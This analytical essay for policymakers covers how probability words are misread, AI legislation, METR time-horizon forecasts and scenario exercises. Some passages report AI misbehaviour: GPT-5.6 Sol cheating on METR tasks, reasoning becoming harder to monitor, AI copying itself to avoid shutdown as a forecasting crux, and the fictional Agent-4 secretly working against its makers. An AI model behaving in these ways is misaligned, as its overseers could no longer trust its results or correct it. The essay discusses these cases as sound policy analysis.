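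### What people hear in "likely"

Policymakers can misread a warning even when it includes a word for how likely the danger is. In 1951 Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who became one of the CIA's most influential analysts, helped to write an intelligence estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

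Kent then asked the other board members what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had discussed the estimate's wording, agreed on it and sent it to the government without noticing that they disagreed about whether the invasion would probably happen.

In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed fixing the meanings of expressions of probability. "Almost certain" would mean about 93 percent, give or take 6, "probable" about 75 percent, give or take 12, and "probably not" about 30 percent, give or take 10. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, objected that numbers made judgements look falsely exact. They had a point, but the policy planning staff had still misunderstood what Kent believed.

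Warnings about AI have the same gap. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". If Scholz had four possible outcomes in mind, the most likely could have a probability of 30 percent, but many readers will take his words to mean more than 50 percent.

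The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, published the kind of scale Kent wanted. In its reports "very likely" means a probability above 90 percent, "likely" above 66, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu, with Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one was meant to convey. Readers took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Giving people the IPCC's table of definitions helped, but many of their answers still fell outside the official ranges.

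Budescu and his colleagues later repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern. Readers' interpretations were closer to the IPCC's meaning when the sentence included the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In an American sample, people's politics and existing beliefs about climate change also affected the number they assigned to a word, so they could interpret a vague term to fit what they already believed.

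These were members of the public reading about the climate, and legislators reading about AI may differ. If the pattern carries over, likelihood words make high probabilities sound lower and low probabilities sound higher. A researcher who thinks a catastrophe is 95 percent likely and calls it "very likely" will sound less worried than she is, and one who thinks it is 2 percent likely and calls it "very unlikely" may leave legislators more frightened than he is. Words like "could" and "may" are worse, because no scale gives them a range.

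### From "harder to monitor" to "unknowable"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The next day Axios published a story headlined "AI models are becoming unknowable". Many current AI models write out some of their reasoning before they answer, and companies have people or other programs read this text for signs of trouble. In the story, Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports several distinct things about how well this works:

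- Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI confirmed this, but said that it was not intentional.
- OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected the thoughts of AI models to keep getting harder to monitor.
- A researcher who had looked into the break-in at Hugging Face said that AI agents now generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor it without help from more AI.
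- The Information, a technology news site, had reported that a new training technique may have made the model's thoughts less transparent. OpenAI disputed this.

All of these describe something becoming harder. "Unknowable" suggests that it is or soon will be impossible, the strongest of the incomprehensibility claims. Mills also opens by saying that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor, but the headline leaves out that they may be getting safer. The headline writer isn't solely to blame, since the article also says that models "are becoming unknowable".

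The reported problems also call for different remedies. If a model writes down too little of its reasoning, a government could ask the company to preserve the written reasoning or find another way to inspect the model. If agents produce more activity than people can read, the government could fund better automated monitoring and ask who checks the monitor. Policymakers can do little with a warning that a model is unknowable. A witness who gives that warning also gives the company an easy rebuttal, because the company only has to show that it can still read some of the model's reasoning. The witness could avoid that rebuttal by saying the model is "harder to monitor than last year's model", and policymakers could then usefully ask how much harder.

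### When loose words become law

Vague language does more damage in a bill than in a newspaper, because courts and companies have to work out what it covers. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had to turn "machines humans cannot control" into a definition for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September 2026.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released on 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they later introduced used a stricter definition, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Under both versions, a system also counts if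 it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The change matters because a system that is as good as people at many things is much easier to build than one that is better at most things. But the later version still doesn't define which people to compare the system with. AI models can already outperform an average adult at many written tasks, but beating the best specialist in each field is much harder. The later version also doesn't define what counts as a domain. If chess, translation and tax law count, plumbing and comforting a child may too, so whether a system is better in "most" domains depends on who writes the list and how long it is.

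The bill goes further by banning systems that show signs of heading towards superintelligence. It names six "precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. The six include the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to hack into computers by getting round restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

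The libertarian magazine Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that people are already using. Its best evidence is that the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said when they announced it that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Both capabilities are on the list. Lawyers could argue over whether a speed-up "greatly" accelerates research, but Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

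The objection is persuasive, whatever one thinks of the magazine's politics. Some of the other traits, as Roll Call describes them, look just as broad. A poker program, for example, deceives humans whenever it bluffs. The bill already has a separate pause for today's most advanced systems, which lasts until a new federal department is staffed and has set rules. If the sponsors reply that they want the ban on precursor traits to stop those systems too, the pause seems redundant. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, which suggests he had a narrower target in mind. Penalties run up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer would want to know exactly what "could lead to" includes.

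The temporary pause has the opposite weakness. Stan reports that it applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (ten million billion billion steps of arithmetic). A company can work out in advance whether its model falls under the rule, and an inspector can check the records. But the threshold measures the computation used in training rather than the danger of the model, so the rule would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough and cover a harmless one trained wastefully.

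The sponsors also lost some support by making the words more specific. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, was a likely ally. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus says he is "OK with the tweet" in which Sanders called for a pause on a technology that its makers can't control. But he opposed the proposal because it went too far, objecting in particular to a permanent ban that the United States would impose alone. Marcus could agree with the tweet, just as so many people could sign the 2023 statement, because it was a general warning that didn't yet commit him to anything he disliked.

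### Hype and distraction

Some critics think that general warnings about extinction do harm even if they are never written into law. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, argues that AI companies benefit from them. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, but AI companies, he writes, talk about future catastrophe. In his view, this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them then stopped. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits.

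This argument makes claims about both motives and effects, and the evidence about motives is circumstantial. Executives who call for a pause and carry on may be insincere, or they may be unwilling to stop while their rivals continue. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that they noticed the story was working than that they planned it. Whatever their motives, a warning that is convenient for the speaker can still be true. Legislators have good reason to discount a company's word about its own product, but that is a reason to look for evidence from people with no commercial interest in it.

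Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to the phrase "God-like AI" in comments to a Senate forum in December 2023 (Omaar, 2023). She argued that religious metaphors polarise people and hinder good-faith work on the risks. She compared the phrase to "the God particle", the nickname of the Higgs boson, and to the public fear, never borne out, that CERN's particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

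The comparison is good on language but weaker on risk. Physicists could answer the fear about black holes by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with at least as much energy as the accelerator's collisions, without destroying it. Nobody has a similar natural experiment for superintelligent AI, and Omaar did not claim otherwise. She said that policymakers cannot know which group of experts is right and should prepare, and she proposed an institute to develop tests for human-level AI and a plan for what to do if a test was positive. Her proposal is more useful to a government than most of the warnings she criticised.

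Other critics share the worry about distraction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar view from the UK's House of Lords, which called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that catastrophic risks were less likely than near-term ones but could not be ruled out. Sceptics evidently use verbal probabilities too, and "cannot be ruled out" covers everything from one in a billion to one in two.

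Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total (3,000, 3,000 and 4,800). All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

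If the critics were right, people who had read about extinction would have cared less about bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how much their average ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (uncertain) |
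| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (uncertain) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (uncertain) |

"Uncertain" means that chance could easily explain the difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to meet the usual one-in-twenty standard by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the standard. It is the only result in the table that fits the distraction claim, and it did not appear again in the larger third study. Every group, including the control group, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

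The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about present harms. They don't rule out a small effect, and in a University of Zurich release Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. The experiments also suggest that such headlines have little effect of any kind, since reading five in a row moved people's view of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make almost the opposite complaint to Kayser-Bril's, that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long.

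Kayser-Bril's main worry, however, is about politicians, and these experiments did not study legislators. A member of the public can worry about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, but a committee has a fixed number of hearings and staff, so time spent on one subject leaves less for the other. To find out whether extinction displaced other subjects in Brussels, someone would have to count the hearings, amendments and staff hours that went to each subject before and after May 2023.

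## Forecasts with numbers and dates

A committee with a fixed number of hearings needs to know how soon a danger might arrive and how likely it is. Forecasters try to estimate both, but a forecast can give a year and still be useless to the committee. The table compares "AI will surpass us by 2030" with a forecast that a legislator could use.

| Part | "AI will surpass us by 2030" | A usable forecast |
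|---|---|---|
| Event | Surpass whom, and at what? A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 | An AI model succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours |
| Resolution criterion | Nobody in particular decides whether it has happened | METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a measurement that reaches eight hours |
| Date | Could mean the start of 2030 or the end | By 31 December 2028 |
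| Probability or range | "Will" implies a certainty that the speaker probably does not feel | 50 percent |
| Whose estimate it is | The speaker's, or that of someone the speaker has read | The median of a group of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026 |
| What would change it | Nothing that the speaker mentions | A best result still below four hours at the end of 2027 would lower it |

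The usable forecast, apart from the invented example in the last row, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It could still use a rule for what happens if METR stops publishing the measurement or changes its method. METR did change its method within seven months of the survey.

### How the time horizon works

Many dated forecasts about AI now depend on METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method's four steps.

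1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
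4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length of task. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the 50 percent time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80 percent is the 80 percent horizon.

The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has an *h* of eight hours and a *k* of 1. Its chance on an eight-hour task is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent, and its chance on a two-hour task is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80 percent. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore two hours. If *k* were one half, the 50 percent horizon would still be eight hours, but the 80 percent horizon would drop to 30 minutes. So a witness who quotes a time horizon without the success rate has left out something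 important.

Even 80 percent is a low standard for many jobs, since it allows one failure in five. With a *k* of 1, the same model would reach 99 percent only on tasks of under five minutes, if the curve held at that level. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

The time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, measured by how long they take to do it, though it is often misread as how long an AI system can work on its own. When the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. The people METR times are new to the task, so someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a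 third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The panel's forecast and the May measurement

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was how long the best 80 percent time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

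The experts' answer implies that the horizon would double every 7.1 months, since growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings and about 8.4 months were left in the year. This is almost exactly the pace that METR (2026) had earlier found for the years since 2019. METR's plot had more recently shown a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by New Year. The median expert seems to have expected the slower pace.

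On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. Measured in doublings, it also accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the growth the experts expected by then, with more than seven months left.

The record changes only when METR finishes measuring a model, which typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't measure every model. It would therefore be wrong to tell a committee that AI doubled in ability in eighteen days. Forecasts of a published figure also depend partly on the publisher's schedule.

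The panel's answers are also hard to reconcile. If the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every 7.1 months, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. But when asked for the date by which an eight-hour horizon was as likely as not, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. For the horizon to reach eight hours only at the end of 2029, progress would have to slow to one doubling every 29 months. Some experts may have expected such a slowdown. Others may have extended a trend line to forecast the hours, but relied on a general sense of how fast technology moves to forecast the year. A witness who cites both figures should check that they don't contradict each other, because a legislator might check too.

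### Ranges and revisions

The medians don't show how unsure each forecaster was. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, gave a range in her forecast of 14 January 2026. The best model at the time had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours. Slightly less than two doublings a year would bring that to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would be less than about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be more than about 40.

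Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". A new model had come out two and a half months after the previous record-holder, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take this estimate literally, because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Readers can still see what she expected, what happened and why she changed her mind, which is far more than most predictions about AI offer.

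Daniel Kokotajlo, who in September had given senators even odds of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, changed his forecast too. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided there was no major deliberate slowdown. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. A senator who quoted the September testimony in late November was therefore using a forecast that Kokotajlo had already changed. Witnesses should date their forecasts and offer to send the committee any changes.

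The group's resolution criterion is weaker. Under it, a superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, and outsiders can't observe which option its managers would prefer. A committee would need something it could inspect, such as the share of a company's experiments that no person designed or approved.

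### Where the figure stands now

METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the model's time horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

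METR released a new version in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks call for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff found none of the tests useful, although Newsroom America reports that recent models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

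A witness who compares a November figure with the 3 hours 6 minutes from May may thus be comparing two different tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to extend the older series by estimating the METR horizon from models' scores on a broader index of benchmarks. This method puts the 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, about eight times what the median expert expected for the end of the year. If that is even roughly right, models had already passed the eight-hour mark that experts expected them to reach in 2030.

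Naam cites the 26.7-hour figure to criticize it. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how well their models do on work that their own employees assign, and Naam calculates that 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This puts the 80 percent horizon for real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was therefore far too low for METR's benchmark but far too high for the companies' own work. The difference doesn't affect the panel's score, because the question specified METR's benchmark, but it matters a great deal to an official who wants to know what AI can do in an office.

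Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of work involved. Real jobs come with vague instructions and depend on things colleagues know but never wrote down, and some tasks employees assign may be impossible for anyone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. A model can complete nearly half of those tasks and still have an 80 percent horizon of minutes if it also fails a fair number of short ones, which would correspond to a low *k* in the formula above.

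Other checks suggest that METR's trend is more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos's horizon could then be anywhere from about 1 hour 20 minutes to just over 7 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, for 26 AI models, tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks taking 30. A steady doubling time therefore does not have to mean steady progress, because raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,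 although both are tenfold increases.

### Forecasting understanding instead of capability

None of these forecasts addresses whether people will understand what AI does. The standard time horizon may be an especially poor guide to that, because METR chose tasks whose results a program can score. A thousand-hour horizon would show that AI can do very long tasks of this kind, but not whether anyone could follow its reasoning or check work that has no automatic test.

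The panel came closest to forecasting human understanding when asked how AI would affect people's abilities over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 72.7 percent thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 58.3 percent thought it would make them better at making difficult decisions. Only 36.9 percent of the public agreed about decisions. These answers still aren't forecasts of understanding, because a person can make better decisions by following good advice that she doesn't understand.

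Researchers could measure understanding more directly by picking AI-written results at random and testing how many of them specialists can explain in a fixed time. For example, a government laboratory could randomly pick 100 changes that AI had made to important software during the year. It would give each change to two engineers who had not worked on it, and they would have 40 hours to write an explanation without help from AI. Other engineers would then use the explanation to predict what happens when somebody alters part of the code. If their predictions were right, the change would count as explained.

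The laboratory would need to do the same with 100 changes written by people, since engineers often can't explain one another's code either. If they could explain 60 percent of the AI's changes and 62 percent of the human ones, AI would be adding little to the problem. The laboratory would also need a sample large enough to detect changes from one year to the next. With 100 results and a true rate of 60 percent, chance alone moves the score by up to about 10 points either way, so the laboratory could easily miss a fall from 60 to 50 percent. With 400 results a year, it would probably detect that fall.

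The laboratory could also record each year how many planted errors reviewers catch and how many of the engineers' written predictions come true. The first score would cover the claim about checking results, and the second would cover the claim about foreseeing actions.

Once a measure like this exists, people can forecast it. A witness could say, "We are 80 percent confident that specialists will be able to explain between 30 and 55 percent of such results in 2028, down from 60 percent this year." These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to be running such a measurement for a government. Without one, forecasters have no past values to extrapolate from, so a committee that wants these forecasts would do well to pay for the measurement first.

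The fixed time can change the result. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have failed such a test on the day of its release but might pass a year later. Officials should set the time to match their own deadlines.

### Wording and rounding

The dates experts give depend heavily on the wording of the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the 50 percent date was 2116.

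The answers for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers may have pictured something narrower when they read "task", or they may have thought harder about jobs like nursing and judging when they read "occupation". A witness can truthfully tell a committee either that experts expect full automation in the 2040s or that they expect it in the 2110s. An honest witness will read the question aloud and mention the other result.

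The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is easy to misread in a subtler way. Its question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead describes AGI as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of such work. The median expert date was 2050, and a newspaper could easily report that experts think AGI is as likely as not by then.

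But the question asked for a date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80 percent chance of that. Multiplying the two medians is rough but good enough here, and it gives a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2065, which becomes 60 percent overall. The overall chance reaches 50 percent about halfway between those dates, in roughly 2057. Ignoring the assumption would put the date about seven years too early.

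Speakers lose information when they turn a numerical forecast into words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common expressions of likelihood, including the ones that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, even after excluding extreme probabilities and short-term questions. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

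Forecasters can work out the cost of rounding from the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability somebody gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *r*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for stating a probability other than *p*. American intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for chances of 20 to 45 percent, a range with a midpoint of 32.5. If the true chance is 22 percent and a reader assumes the midpoint, the penalty is 0.105², or about 0.011, on top of an unavoidable 0.172. That penalty is small for a single forecast, but "unlikely" also covers a chance of 44 percent, and an official might well prepare for a disaster at 44 percent and not at 22.

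### Probabilities of extinction

Geopolitical tournaments ask questions that usually get an answer within months, so researchers can score the forecasters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that nothing similar exists for human extinction in their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI causing extinction shouldn't carry weight in policy, because they rest only on personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction, and nothing else is similar enough to count. Astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody has laws like that for AI.

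A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much, because the probabilities are so small. It would take hundreds of comparable questions to tell whether a forecaster's "1 percent" should have been 0.1 percent. Out of 300 such events, about three should happen if the forecaster is right, and probably none if the true figure is 0.1 percent. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

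A natural reply is that governments judge the risk even if they refuse to write down an estimate. A committee that does nothing about extinction is acting as though the risk is small or its own actions would not reduce it. If even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260, is right, the risk is higher than any regulator would accept for an airliner crashing. But Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that figure, and the comparison fails if the real one could as easily be one in a million. They advise choosing policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. That seems sensible for funding research or requiring incident reports, which are cheap. It helps less in deciding whether to pause AI development, because whether a pause is justified depends on how large the risk is.

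Another reply is to look for nearer events that would change people's minds. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who worried that AI could cause human extinction work with sceptics to find such events. One of the most promising was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The two groups could at least agree on what to watch for, although the answer would resolve only a small part of their disagreement.

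Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a bare probability of extinction, and it applies equally to a single probability for a whole future scenario. It is much weaker against forecasts of time horizons or explanation rates, which people can score within a year or two. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests.

### How audiences react

Some campaigners hope that a closer date will make people take AI more seriously. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, divided at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no date. Everyone then said how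 worried they were about losing their job and which policies they supported.

Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase people's concern, or their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

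UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a date two years away. This would be a useful lesson for witnesses if it held up, but the result doesn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did, because one group can just pass the test of significance and another just miss it even when the two barely differ. The university's own article also opens by saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 finding.

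The experiment was also about jobs, and none of the groups read a probability. It gives campaigners no reason to expect an earlier date to win public support for a policy, so a witness might as well give the date she believes.

Officials may react differently from the public, especially to probabilities. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser described risky operations, such as a hostage rescue, to national security professionals. Some were given the uncertainties in words and others were given the same uncertainties in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more interested in gathering information first. Intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers do the opposite, making guesses look scientific and encouraging leaders to gamble.

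This is encouraging for a researcher who wants Congress to pay for testing, but its implications for a ban or a pause are less clear. In a hostage rescue, everyone agrees that sending in the soldiers is the risky choice. With AI, some legislators think the risky choice is to keep developing it, and others think it is to stop while China continues. Numbers might therefore make both groups more cautious and leave them further apart.

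In a separate experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser had professionals estimate probabilities themselves. Those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words, and the problem was worst among the least accurate. A committee that asks every witness for a percentage on the spot may therefore get its most extreme answers from the people who know least. It could ask each witness in advance for a few past forecasts and their outcomes.

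## Scenarios and tabletop exercises

Scenario exercises are meant to show a committee what the danger from future AI would look like from a government office and what officials there would have to decide. A probability only helps the committee judge how worried to be. The main kinds of exercise are a single detailed story, a set of contrasting futures, and a game in which people play the decision-makers.

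### One detailed story

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable models, one of which China steals. By September 2027 the newest, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and is secretly working against its makers. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

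The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and started again. They drew on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first and added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

AI 2027 is a scenario to read rather than take part in, although readers could win prizes for the best alternative scenarios. It describes a chain of causes with dates and figures, such as annual revenue of $35 billion for the fictional company OpenBrain in 2026. Readers can compare these with what happens, which they can't do with a general warning.

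### Several contrasting futures

Scenario writers can describe several possible futures without saying which one they expect. They usually choose a few important uncertainties and vary them to produce different futures. The UK's Government Office for Science did this in 2023 for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It varied how capable the systems become, who controls them, how safe they are, how widely people use them and how well countries cooperate. The result was five futures for 2030, with titles ranging from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge".

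The American research organisation RAND wrote eight scenarios for the future of AGI, here meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In "Cold War 2", many groups develop AGI and America's rivals gain power. In "The New '90s", centralised development puts the United States well ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction.

Officials often discuss such futures in a workshop. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), describes a full-day workshop that CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office held in the spring of 2025 for people from government, universities and business. The most useful product of such a workshop is a list of policies that would help in several of the futures. A duty to report serious AI incidents, for example, would be a small burden if AI progress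 fell short of expectations, and could matter a great deal if it were in place before a malfunction. But readers given five futures can easily assume that each has a one-in-five chance, when the writers may think some are much likelier than others.

### Games

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Most had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had 20 to 60.

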